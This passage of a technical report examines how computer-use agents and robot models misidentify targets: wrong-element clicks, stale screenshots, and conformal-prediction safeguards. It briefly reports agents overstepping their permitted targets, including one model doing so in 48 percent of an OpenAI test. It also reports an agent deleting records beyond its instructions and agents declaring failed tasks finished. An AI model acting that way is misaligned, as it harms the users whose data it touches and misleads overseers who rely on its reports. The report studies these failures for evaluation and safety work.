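A computer-use agent has no gripper to watch, so a tester has to work out from a log which element or record a click reached and whether the agent chose it or hit it by accident.

### From instruction to click

Suppose the accounts agent has to delete Norbury-0471. It receives the instruction, a list of its earlier actions and a screenshot. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual output as a statement of intent in words and a mouse or keyboard event. The intent might be "Click the delete icon in the row for Norbury-0471", and the event a left click at (1412, 436). The accounting program responds to whatever element is at that point.

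The click can go wrong in three ways:

| Error | What the agent means to click | What it clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong element | The archive icon in the row for 0471 | That icon |
| Poor aim | The delete icon in the row for 0471 | Blank space or a neighbouring element |
| Wrong record | The delete icon in the row for 0417 | That icon |

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, give examples from test runs. One agent chose the right menu item but clicked slightly beside it, which is poor aim. Another needed the second page of a document but clicked the thumbnail of the third. A third put a formula into a spreadsheet's "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned". In the last two cases, the agent performed a suitable kind of action on the wrong page or column.

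Choosing the wrong record is a special case of choosing the wrong element, but it is harder to notice because the agent presses the right kind of button. Misplaced clicks can also go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues point out that a checking model that relies on the agent's stated intent may approve a click even when its coordinates don't match that intent.

### Where wrong clicks land

Accuracy scores don't distinguish between wrong clicks. In the ConClick study (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues examined where the wrong clicks landed. They ran ten models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 16,164 examples from five datasets, for a total of 161,640 predictions. A separate program, OmniParser-v2, marked the icons and text on every screenshot.

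The researchers sorted the wrong clicks into four classes. A click was near if it fell inside a rectangle three times as wide and three times as high as the target, centred on the target. In an invoice list, the classes might look like this:

| | On another element | On the background |
|---|---|---|
| Near | The edit icon beside the delete icon | The gap between the two icons |
| Far | The delete icon of another invoice | The empty margin of the page |

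Clicks on other elements made up about 74 to 88 percent of the errors, depending on the dataset. The share ranged from 64 to 95 percent across pairs of models and datasets, and far clicks on other elements were always the largest class of error.

When the models' clicks missed the target, they hit another element more often than crowded screens would explain. The researchers used the share of the screen that elements cover to calculate how often a random click outside the target would hit one. The median for the ten models was 23 to 39 percent, depending on the dataset, while the observed median was 74 to 89 percent.

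The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the models chose those elements. Buttons are usually next to other buttons, so a model that aims at the right icon in a toolbar and narrowly misses will hit another icon more often than a random click would. The large number of far errors is weaker evidence against poor aim than it seems, because "far" is relative to the target's size. For an icon 20 pixels across, the rectangle reaches only 30 pixels from the centre. If the rows of the invoice list are 40 pixels apart, a click on the next row's delete icon counts as far.

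Better evidence is that different models often picked the same distractor. Where at least two models were wrong, two or more of them picked the same element in 55 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the dataset. Some of this agreement could be chance. If five models each picked one of 50 wrong elements at random, at least two would agree about 19 percent of the time. But where at least five models were wrong, five or more picked the same element in 13 to 28 percent of examples. With random picks among 50 elements, that would happen less than once in 10,000 examples, even if all ten models were wrong.

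Many of these errors therefore depend on the screen and the instruction rather than being random. But the ten models are not fully independent. For example, GTA1-7B is a further trained version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was also among the ten. The models' agreement may partly reflect shared training.

Poor aim probably explains some of the rest. Most errors were far from the target, but the rectangles near it contained at least 2.7 times as many errors per unit area as elsewhere on the screen. This held for every model and dataset, and for all four rectangle sizes the researchers tried.

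The classification seems fairly reliable. Two people checked 100 clicks that the software had classified as off-target and agreed with it on 92. The researchers also had an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, review 500 clicks on other elements, and in 94 percent of cases it judged that only the annotated target fitted the instruction. Few of these clicks therefore seem to have hit harmless duplicates, like the repeated links that Yuan and colleagues found on a code-hosting site. It is less clear how many would do damage, because OmniParser-v2 marks plain text as well as buttons, and a click on a heading may do nothing.

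A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how often it clicks the wrong element. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, GUI-Libra-8B was correct more often than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8 against 49.7 percent). But it also clicked wrong elements more often (38.2 against 33.0 percent), and those clicks usually matter more for expected harm. Across nine models, accuracy and wrong-element clicks were almost uncorrelated on this test (−0.12) but had strong negative correlations on two others (−0.88 and −0.82).

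### Training a model against its distractors

In ordinary training, a model learns to produce the coordinates of the target's centre from a screenshot and an instruction, but the training doesn't show it which wrong element it would otherwise have picked. ConClick adds a comparison between the target and that wrong element.

To find realistic distractors, the researchers had GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B click on training screenshots and kept the cases where both clicked the same wrong element. Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked that the annotated target was right and the shared choice was wrong. This left 4,292 target-distractor pairs, and the researchers added the same number of ordinary examples.

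They used these examples to train Qwen3-VL-8B. For each element on the screen, ConClick computes a score *S* from the attention that the model pays to the patches showing that element just before it answers. If *t* is the target and *j* the known distractor, the training adds the penalty

*L* = −ln(*e*^(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>) / Σ*ᵣ* *e*^(*S*<sub>*r*</sub>)) + ½ ln(1 + *e*^(0.3 + *S*<sub>*j*</sub> − *S*<sub>*t*</sub>))

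The sum covers the target, the known distractor and up to three other elements with the highest current scores. The first term becomes small when the target scores well above all the others. The second term compares the target with the known distractor alone, and the 0.3 encourages a clear lead.

Suppose the target, "Review details", scores 1.0 and the only other candidate, "Pay now", scores 1.2. The penalty is about 1.29. If training raises the target's score to 2.2 and the score for "Pay now" stays the same, the penalty falls to 0.51. The model still answers with coordinates, but the penalty influences them because training adjusts the layers that produce both the attention and the answer.

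Before this training, when Qwen3-VL-8B clicked in the wrong place, its attention did not consistently favour the target. By contrast, the attention of the robot model π<sub>0.5</sub> was usually on the moved object even when its arm went elsewhere. On screens where training corrected Qwen3-VL-8B's click, its attention shifted towards the target.

The table shows average results on three tests, in percent. The last column is the remainder, which includes clicks on the background and unusable answers.

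| Training | Correct | Other element | Background or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3 | 25.9 | 6.8 |
| Random examples, ordinary method | 70.7 | 24.3 | 5.0 |
| ConClick's examples, ordinary method | 72.0 | 23.8 | 4.2 |
| ConClick's examples, with the penalty | 74.2 | 22.5 | 3.3 |

Average accuracy rose by 6.9 points, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 11.3, from 54.7 to 66.0 percent. But about half of the average gain came from ordinary training on an equal number of random examples. ConClick's choice of examples added 1.3 points, and the penalty added 2.2. Two other models gained 1.7 and 2.3 points over ordinary training on random examples, compared with 3.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

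The method was meant to reduce clicks on distractors, but these dangerous clicks fell by only 13 percent, while background and unusable clicks fell by half. Distractors therefore accounted for 87 percent of the trained model's errors, up from 79 percent. A second look at enlarged parts of the screen raised accuracy by another three points.

More training data doesn't always help. *GUI-Perturbed* trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on up to 25,000 examples, some with altered layouts and others from existing datasets, and both kinds lowered its accuracy. The training was more restricted, adjusting only 0.04 percent of the model's parameters. Since even random examples improved Qwen3-VL-8B in the ConClick study, the distractor pairs alone can't explain the different outcomes.

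### Scores of the strongest agents

Larger models click much more accurately than those in the ConClick study. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3 percent, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9 percent.

Agents also complete most of the tasks in some tests they once failed. OSWorld-Verified gives an agent whole tasks on a desktop computer. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed a best success rate of 90.2 percent in August, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on an offline version of the newer OSWorld 2.0, but that score is not comparable with the OSWorld-Verified rates because the test gives credit for partly completed tasks.

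Claude Fable 5's single-click accuracy doesn't translate directly into success on tasks. With its 87.3 percent accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, it would complete a ten-click task only about 26 percent of the time (0.873¹⁰) if every click were as hard as those in the benchmark and it could not repair any mistake. Its task success rate of 86 percent implies that clicks in ordinary software are easier, that the agent repairs many mistakes, or both. The agent can repair a mistake only if it notices it and can still undo it.

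These scores don't separate clicks on other elements from clicks on the background. GPT-6 Astra's 7.3 percent error rate would mean about 115 wrong clicks on the 1,581 examples that Zhang and colleagues used. In their model, the share of errors that hit other elements rose as accuracy improved. If the same is true of much stronger models, most of their errors would be clicks on other elements, but this is a guess based on one small model.

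### Wrong clicks in whole tasks

*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on materials-science software, which has crowded toolbars and rarely appears in training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate on tasks in graphical programs, at 25 percent. The researchers also inspected runs by another model, Doubao-seed-1-8, and found that about 30 percent of its runs in graphical programs contained at least one grounding error, here meaning a click on the wrong control. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs.

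In one run, the agent had to arrange two spectra for comparison in Avantage, a program for analysing surface measurements. It repeatedly clicked icons that resembled the one it needed, and each click opened a new data grid. These errors did little damage and were plainly visible on the screen. By step 40 there were 19 data grids, and the agent had not yet selected both spectra. It used up its 50 steps without finishing.

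Wrong clicks probably cause a minority of failures. Doubao-seed-1-8 failed 76 percent of the tasks in graphical programs. If the inspected runs are typical, about 15 percent of all runs never recovered from a wrong click, which would be a fifth of the failures. In other runs, the agent stopped too early, repeated useless steps or didn't know how the software worked. The estimate of a fifth is rough because it relies on approximate shares for a single model and a run can fail for several reasons.

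Some of these failures would not have appeared in the agent's own reports. Doubao-seed-1-8 had failed about 44 percent of the tasks in graphical programs that it declared finished.

Choi and colleagues use "grounding error" more narrowly, only for cases where the agent intends the right target but its click misses. They count intending the wrong target as a misunderstanding of the task or of the screen. An AI judge found grounding errors in 27.5 percent of the cases it labelled for GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, and in 70.0 percent on a set of web tasks with many small click targets.

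The label includes misses that hit the background and excludes deliberate clicks on the wrong element, so neither figure is a rate of misassociation. The figures also can't be compared with the 30 percent from Wu and colleagues, who counted wrong clicks regardless of what the agent intended.

### The right button in the wrong record

In an invoice list, every row has the same delete icon, so the word "delete" doesn't identify the target. The agent has to find the number 0471 and then the icon in the same row. *GUI-Perturbed* tested a related skill on 390 web page elements. One version of each instruction named the element, and the other described its position relative to a neighbour, such as "the button above 'Email'". *GUI-Perturbed* also shrank the pages to 70 percent of their size, as a user might with browser zoom. The table gives the percentage of correct clicks.

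| Model | By name | By position | By position, 70 percent zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

All three models did much worse when they had to find an element by its position relative to another. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extensive further training on interfaces, was better than the original at finding elements by name but worse at finding them by position, so improvement at matching names may not carry over to choosing the right row. Having UI-TARS-1.5-7B write out its reasoning first narrowed the gap between its scores on the two kinds of instruction from 63 to 49 points.

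This is indirect evidence about invoice lists. The test didn't use rows of identical buttons, and its accuracy figures don't show how often a wrong click hit a similar button elsewhere. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

A redesign can also change which elements an agent confuses. When the researchers shuffled the buttons and changed the pages' style, average accuracy changed little, but the outcome changed for 15 percent of clicks, with 378 becoming wrong and 320 becoming right. A company that redesigns its accounts page after testing an agent can't assume that the buttons that passed the test are still safe.

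An agent can also enter the correct file name in the wrong dialog. JADE, a program for X-ray diffraction, starts with an open dialog that accepts only reference patterns. If an agent enters the name of its sample file there, the program gets stuck. When Wu and colleagues removed the hints that included a warning about this, the success rate of Doubao-seed-1-8 on 20 JADE tasks fell from 25 to 5 percent. Other effects may have contributed to the drop, but they name this dialog as a main cause of failure.

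To detect such errors, a test has to check which record the agent changed. In one Avantage task, the agent has to copy a spectrum from window A to window B and add 3,333 to the copy. The scoring program checks the number and, separately, whether the changed spectrum is in window B. An agent that changed the original would get credit for the number but fail the task.

### When the screen is out of date

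An agent can choose the right record and aim accurately but still click the wrong one, because it acts on a screenshot that is several seconds old. Lee and colleagues measured an average of 8.2 seconds per step for an agent using Qwen3-VL-32B, and 17.4 seconds when a second model checked its actions.

Suppose the accounts page shows the newest invoices first, with Norbury-0417 directly above Norbury-0471. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to click the delete icon for 0471. Before it clicks, a new invoice appears at the top and every row moves down by one. The icon for 0417 is now where the icon for 0471 was, so the click deletes the wrong invoice. The agent clicks at fixed coordinates and, unlike a tracking filter, makes no allowance for movement since the screenshot.

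If new invoices arrive at random, the probability that at least one arrives during the delay is

P(change) = 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*M*)

where *T* is the delay and *M* is the average time between invoices. With one invoice every five minutes, the probability is 2.7 percent for a delay of 8.2 seconds and 5.6 percent for 17.4 seconds. This assumes that the whole step falls between the screenshot and the click, and Lee and colleagues measured only the time, not these errors. But it shows that a slow check can prevent one kind of misassociation while making another more likely, unless the agent takes a fresh screenshot afterwards.

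Many tests are unlikely to reveal this problem. The ConClick and *GUI-Perturbed* studies used still screenshots. Wu and colleagues gave each run its own copy of the software, so no other user could change anything. They also gave agents a wait action for slow programs, but that helps only if the agent expects a change. In a shared accounts system, colleagues and automatic imports can change the list at any time.

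An agent can also target an element it remembers from an earlier screen. To save space, agents often keep a full list of their past actions but only the most recent screenshots. If the agent noted that Norbury-0471 was in the third row and someone then sorted the list, the note would refer to another invoice, much as track number 4474 on the Vincennes came to refer to another aircraft.

Experiments with stored screenshots offer weak support for this explanation. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from relevant past runs, misreadings of the current screen fell from 73.1 to 69.6 percent, but grounding errors rose from 27.5 to 36.1 percent. The researchers attribute the rise to irrelevant detail in the old screenshots distracting the model. Some clicks may instead have gone to where an element had been in the old screenshot, but the labels don't distinguish these causes.

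When they stored only small crops around the earlier actions, all four kinds of failure they tracked were less common than with no stored images. This fits both explanations, because a crop removes the distracting detail and most of the visual information about where the element was.

The zoom test gives clearer evidence of remembered positions, although these came from training rather than from earlier in the task. Each model saw only the shrunken page, but the researchers observed some clicks on whatever was now at the target's full-size position. These errors resemble those of the robot arms that went to an object's usual place after it had moved. Across all the zoom comparisons, 485 clicks changed from correct to wrong and 241 from wrong to correct. The researchers didn't report how many of the 485 went to the full-size position.

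### Wrong matches and exceeded instructions

An agent that deletes the wrong file or writes to the wrong person has not necessarily made a misassociation. The accounts agent might delete Norbury-0417 because it mistakes that invoice for 0471, or it might do so knowingly because it has decided to clear out all the old Norbury invoices. The firm loses the same record either way, but in the first case the agent needs better matching, and in the second it needs stricter limits on what it may do.

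In response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. These results don't measure misassociation, because a model can attack a system without permission even when it hasn't mistaken that system for the permitted one.

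Combined safety scores can obscure whether a model confused objects or overstepped. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A reduction in either kind of error could lower such a rate.

An investigator can often tell the causes apart if the log contains the screenshot, the agent's stated intent and the click coordinates. If the agent named 0471 as its target but the coordinates fall on the icon for 0417, it aimed badly. If it called 0417 the duplicate that the user asked to delete, it chose the wrong record. If it described 0417 as one more invoice worth removing, it exceeded its instructions. The investigator also needs a screenshot from the moment of the click to recognise an out-of-date screen, because the coordinates fall on the right icon in the earlier screenshot.

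## Testing a match before acting on it

A tracker has four ways to avoid acting on a doubtful match. It can reject a poor match, require the best match to be clearly better than the second-best, keep several possible matches until more measurements arrive, or report how likely the match is to be wrong. All four use the covariance matrix *S*, which describes how large the tracker's errors usually are. A learned model has no such matrix, so each method needs a substitute for *S*.

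### Refusing when nothing matches

A tracker's gate can reject every measurement in a scan, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) usually reaches for something even when the object named in the instruction is absent. π<sub>0.5</sub> did this in the InstructMove tests.

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to turn down such requests by adding false requests to simulated demonstrations of nine tasks. Some named a plausible object from a related task, such as a safe when the scene held only a jar. The model learned to reply that it saw no safe and to ask whether the user meant the jar. Other requests were absurd, such as to open "the top elephant", and the model learned to decline and stop.

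The trained model caught every plausible false request in the tests. It caught all the absurd ones in seven tasks and 80 percent of them in the other two, while LLARVA, the VLA the researchers started from, caught none. The trained model succeeded on 42.7 percent of ordinary requests, against 38.7 percent for LLARVA, so learning to refuse did not measurably reduce its success on them. But the test requests followed much the same patterns as the training requests, and the scenes contained few distractors. The overall score also overstates the model's ability because it averages results on ordinary and false requests, so the model scored 50 percent on the jar-closing task even though it never closed a jar.

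*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of bad instructions. Its 14,412 examples include wrong colours, wrong shapes, absent objects, movements the arm can't make, unsafe requests and nonsense. The researchers made many of them by changing one word, for instance asking for an orange block when the scene had a blue one. A VLM receives the scene and the instruction, then outputs a marker that either starts a separate movement policy or rejects the request. In the main test, each run began with a bad instruction and continued with a series of ordinary tasks. RationalVLA had a 14.5 percent higher success rate on the last task than the other systems and completed 0.94 more tasks on average. These scores leave out the bad instruction itself, so they don't show how often the model rejected it.

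Computer-use agents also tend to click on something even when the target is absent. OSWorld-G, a test of finding elements on a desktop screen, contains 54 instructions whose target is not on the screen. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator and several large open models declined none of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 38.9 percent. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

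AdaGround adds a check that needs no training. It draws a red circle at the proposed click, then asks the model whether the circle lies on the requested element and whether anything on the screen could carry out the instruction. If the average probability of "yes" is below 3 percent, the agent doesn't click. In 54 cases where the target was absent from the screen, the check caught 15 with Qwen3-VL-8B and only 8 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. It wrongly refused fewer than 1 percent of valid instructions, but the low threshold that made this possible also caused it to miss most of the absent targets.

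In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) apply the tracker's formula to a VLA. They record the model's internal state just before it produces each movement and compute the Mahalanobis distance between that state and the average state in normal runs. The robot can pause if the distance exceeds a threshold, which they set from recorded runs because these distances may not follow a chi-square distribution. The formula is the same as in a gate, but here it tests whether the situation is familiar, so it may not flag a robot that is about to take the white cup from a familiar counter.

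### Why an existence check cannot choose between two cups

Suppose a system gives each candidate *j* a score *sⱼ* for how well it fits the instruction. It refuses to act unless

max*ⱼ* *sⱼ* ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. With τ = 0.5, a score of 0.60 for the white cup and 0.55 for the blue one passes. The result would be the same if the two scores changed places, because the test uses only the highest score and ignores which cup it belongs to.

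In the kitchen, a system can correctly confirm that there is a cup left of the kettle and still bring the white one by mistake. Both Norbury invoices also exist, so checking that an invoice exists wouldn't catch a mix-up between them. Training on absent objects doesn't necessarily help, since a model can learn to notice that a scene contains no safe without learning to tell two cups apart.

Checking the chosen candidate is more useful, and AdaGround does this with a red circle. If the circle lands on the icon for Norbury-0417, the model may notice the wrong number. But the same model chooses the candidate and checks it. Wang and colleagues warn that if the model prefers a plausible but wrong element, that preference affects every later decision that relies on the check. In addition, many of AdaGround's choices were between two candidates that both scored close to 1.

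### Requiring a clear lead

In the tracking example with two cups, the better pairing had a probability of 0.94 and the other 0.06. A computer-use agent normally produces one pair of coordinates and no runner-up. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, obtain one by running the model ten times on the same screen with some randomness. They group the clicks into regions and score each region by how densely the clicks fall there. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two highest scores, the ambiguity is

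*U* = 1 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *S*₁

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If "Review details" scores 0.6 and "Pay now" scores 0.3, *U* is 0.5. A tie gives 1, and a large lead gives a value near 0.

This margin is a weak test by itself. Such measures are commonly scored by the probability that a random wrong click gets a higher uncertainty value than a random correct one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the margin scored 0.48, 0.62 and 0.63 for three models. Adding two measures of how widely the clicks spread over all the regions raised the scores to 0.82, 0.63 and 0.75.

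Repeated runs measure how consistent a model is, but a consistent model can be wrong. Suppose a model clicks the wrong button, "Pay now", 90 percent of the time and the correct button 10 percent of the time. There is about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten runs will click "Pay now", leaving the correct button out of the candidates. A tracker keeps the second cup as a candidate because it detects the cups before scoring each match. An agent could similarly list every element on the screen and score each one. The correct element would still need to score highest, and the ConClick study found that different models often click the same wrong element.

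### A second look before the click

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ConClick, also built ReClick, which compares several candidate clicks. The model first clicks on the full screenshot. ReClick then divides the screenshot into four overlapping regions and picks the two where the model's attention scores are highest, since these may contain other possible targets. It adds a third crop around the first click, doubles the size of all three crops, and has the model click once in each. Together with the first click, these give up to four different candidates.

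For each candidate, ReClick calculates the probability the model assigns to those coordinates in the other views that show the same spot. It excludes the view that produced the candidate because including it would tend to inflate the score. It also measures how close the candidate is to the others. It then puts both scores on a common scale, adds them with equal weight, and clicks on the candidate with the highest total.

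The table gives the results for the trained ConClick model, in percent.

| Test | Correct, one look | Correct, ReClick | Other element, one look | Other element, ReClick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 66.0 | 72.4 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| OSWorld-G | 70.2 | 71.8 | 24.1 | 23.7 |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 13.1 | 12.1 |

Most of the gain is on ScreenSpot-Pro, where many targets are small. Enlarging the image probably accounts for much of it, but comparing candidates seems to matter too, since ZoomClick, which zooms in repeatedly without comparing them, reached only 66.9 percent there with the same model.

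Like multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT), ReClick keeps several possibilities before it chooses, but it gets no later measurements because all its views come from one screenshot. A closer view can show that an invoice number ends in 17 and not 71, but it can't show anything that the screenshot doesn't contain. Mistakes can also recur from view to view, and the shared mistake then scores well for closeness. ReClick also always clicks, so it can't leave the match open.

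Keeping rival candidates preserves correct answers that a single attempt would lose, but choosing the right candidate remains difficult. AdaGround runs two different zooming procedures, which were right on 59.6 and 63.5 percent of ScreenSpot-Pro with Qwen3-VL-8B. At least one of them was right on 68.9 percent. Letting the model choose between the two answers with the red-circle check gave 65.6 percent, about 39 percent of the possible improvement over the better procedure.

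### When an action cannot be undone

MHT can revise an earlier match because assigning a radar measurement to the wrong aircraft doesn't alter the measurement. But an agent that deletes the wrong invoice can't restore it just by recognising the mistake at the next step.

An agent can often get the later evidence itself by taking a harmless action first. The accounts agent could open the invoice it believes to be Norbury-0471, read the number and amount on its page, and delete it from there if they match. Opening the wrong invoice would waste a few seconds. A robot could move its camera closer to a cup before picking it up. The agent can then keep considering both candidates until the last step it can still reverse.

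If no harmless action settles the matter, the choice depends on what an error would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the leading candidate is right, *c* the cost of acting on the wrong one, and *k* the cost of asking the user. Assuming that the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*c* > *k*

With *p* = 0.94 and a loss of 150 euros for deleting the wrong invoice, the expected loss is 9 euros. If a question takes up one euro's worth of an employee's time, the agent should ask unless *p* is above 99.3 percent. If the agent is only opening the invoice, a mistake costs perhaps 10 cents and the expected loss is 0.6 cents, so it should go ahead without asking.

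The rule is only as good as *p*, and a VLM's stated probabilities can be as unreliable as those of a badly calibrated tracker.

### Conformal prediction with two cups

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a list of candidates containing the right one at a chosen rate, even when a model's probabilities are unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

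Suppose the kitchen robot should keep the target on its list 95 percent of the time.

1. The developers collect 99 calibration cases, each with a scene, an instruction and the correct object.
2. The model assigns a probability to every candidate in each scene. The case's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct object, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The developers sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take number 95, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Say this score is 0.90.
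4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.
5. If exactly one candidate remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the probabilities are 0.94 for the blue cup and 0.06 for the white one, only the blue cup remains a candidate, and the robot brings it. If they are 0.80 and 0.20, both cups remain candidates, and the robot asks which one the person wants.

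If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, which would put the right cup on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model were overconfident and often gave the right cup only 0.03, the 95th-lowest of the 99 scores might be 0.97. The robot would then keep any candidate with a probability of at least 0.03, so it would ask a question even when the model gave one cup 0.94 and another 0.06.

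In KnowNo, a language model writes several possible next steps as multiple-choice options, and the system adds "an option not listed here" so the robot can reject all the others. One test instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one.

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan. It holds only if the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and the robot can carry out the plan. If the robot's vision software swaps two cups in that description, the robot can choose the right plan and still lift the wrong cup.

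### From plans to movements

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies the choice more directly to the robot's movements. In its system, UPS, the robot proposes ten movements. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, one VLM describes the outcomes in words, and a second VLM assigns probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above". If one movement remains after the conformal step, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm.

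UPS also lists what the user might have meant before it evaluates the movements. For the cup left of the kettle, it could treat "left" as the robot's left and the user's left separately, then add up the probabilities for each cup. Without this step, a model may miss the second meaning, especially if all ten movements go to the same cup.

After calibration on 80 cases with a target of 85 percent, UPS's lists reached that target in one simulated and two real tasks. In one of the real tasks, the robot had to put a green cup in a bin for clean or dirty dishes. When the instruction didn't specify the bin, UPS succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a similar system without calibrated questions. The tests used diffusion policies, which generate movements from random noise, but the method would also work with a VLA that can propose several different movements. The guarantee now depends on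 the VLM's descriptions. If the VLM describes lifting the white cup as lifting the blue one, UPS can approve the wrong movement.

SentryVLA applies conformal prediction directly to a VLA's movements. It trains a second model to predict how much each proposed movement differs from what a human demonstrator would do, then uses calibration cases to turn that prediction into an upper limit on the difference. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest limit. Lyu and colleagues report better choices in simulation and on a real robot. But the guarantee applies to a single proposed movement, and choosing the lowest limit among several favours movements whose difference the second model has underestimated. SentryVLA also has no list of objects, so it can't show the user which two cups it might be confusing.

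### Uncertainty measures for computer-use agents

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, compared 27 measures of uncertainty on four open models and four sets of screenshots. The most reliable measures use the model's internal state to estimate whether a click is wrong. The best of them scored between 0.76 and 0.89 in all 16 combinations of model and screenshot set, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

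Companies usually don't give access to the internal state of closed models, so the researchers could test only eight measures on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One was to ask the model how confident it was. On the easiest set of screenshots, this measure scored 0.97 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of the eight measures on an open model barely predicted their ranking on a closed one, with an average correlation of 0.08, so developers have to test the measures on the model their agent will use.

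The researchers also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click that should contain the centre of the target 90 percent of the time. On OSWorld-G, the best method for one model, POINTS-GUI-G-8B, reduced the radius from 743 to 481 pixels. If the rows of an invoice list are 40 pixels apart, the smaller circle still spans about 24 rows. The 90 percent guarantee may be correct, but an agent that asked for confirmation whenever the circle contained two delete icons would ask every time. For an invoice list, it makes more sense to calibrate a set of candidate rows than an area of the screen.

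SafeGround offers a guarantee closer to what a user of such an agent needs. It limits the share of wrong clicks among those the agent makes without help. Developers choose this limit, and SafeGround uses calibration screens to find the highest uncertainty at which the agent may still click. Above that, it passes the screen to a stronger model.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, Wang and colleagues tested limits of 34 to 50 percent on the share of accepted clicks that could be wrong. GTA1-7B couldn't meet any limit below 46 percent. At the strictest limit, which still allows about one accepted click in three to be wrong, Holo1.5-7B with Gemini 3 Pro as its backup was correct 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 and 53.3 percent for the two models alone.

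Much stricter limits on the error rate require more data as well as better models. Even 300 accepted clicks without a mistake show only that the error rate is below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test with the backup model used a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 screens, for calibration, and Holo1.5-7B would get about 166 of them right. Even if SafeGround accepted exactly those 166, the lowest limit it could certify would be 1.8 percent.

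### What the 95 percent leaves out

The conformal guarantee is an average over scenes. Suppose the cups look clearly different in 90 percent of scenes, and the robot's list always includes the right one. In the other 10 percent, two cups look alike, and the list includes the right one half the time. The average is 95 percent, but someone whose cups all look alike would get a list that omits the right cup half the time. Developers could calibrate separately on look-alike cups, but they would need a full set of such cases.

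The guaranteed rate is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 cases, roughly one set in ten would give a true rate below 92 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold until the target held with 99 percent confidence for the set they had collected.

When a robot can ask questions, its overall failure rate can understate how often it fails when acting alone. Suppose it asks in 67 percent of scenes and acts alone in the other 33 percent. If all the failures happen when it acts alone, an overall failure rate of 5 percent means that about 15 percent of its independent actions are wrong. These failures also come without warning, and integrity risk measures failures of this kind.

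A more serious assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. In simulation, π<sub>0.5</sub> did well when objects were in their usual places and badly when another object was in the requested object's place. Developers who calibrated only on the usual layouts could set a threshold at which the robot hardly ever asks, even when the instruction shortcut sends its arm to the wrong object. Redesigning an accounts page or switching to a new model can also make the assumption false, and developers can't tell this from the calculation.

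Long tasks need a guarantee of their own. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 20 steps without an error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If errors clustered in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks would succeed, but a developer can't count on that. If steps are independent, each one would have to be right 99.74 percent of the time for the whole task to succeed 95 percent of the time.

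KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks. Each calibration case is a complete sequence of correct steps, and its score comes from the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability. With 99 such tasks, the threshold is again score number 95, and the right option is on the list at every step in at least 95 percent of tasks. The steps no longer have to be independent, but new tasks still have to resemble the calibration tasks. Calibrating this way also lowers the threshold for keeping options, so the robot asks more questions.

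### What questions cost the user

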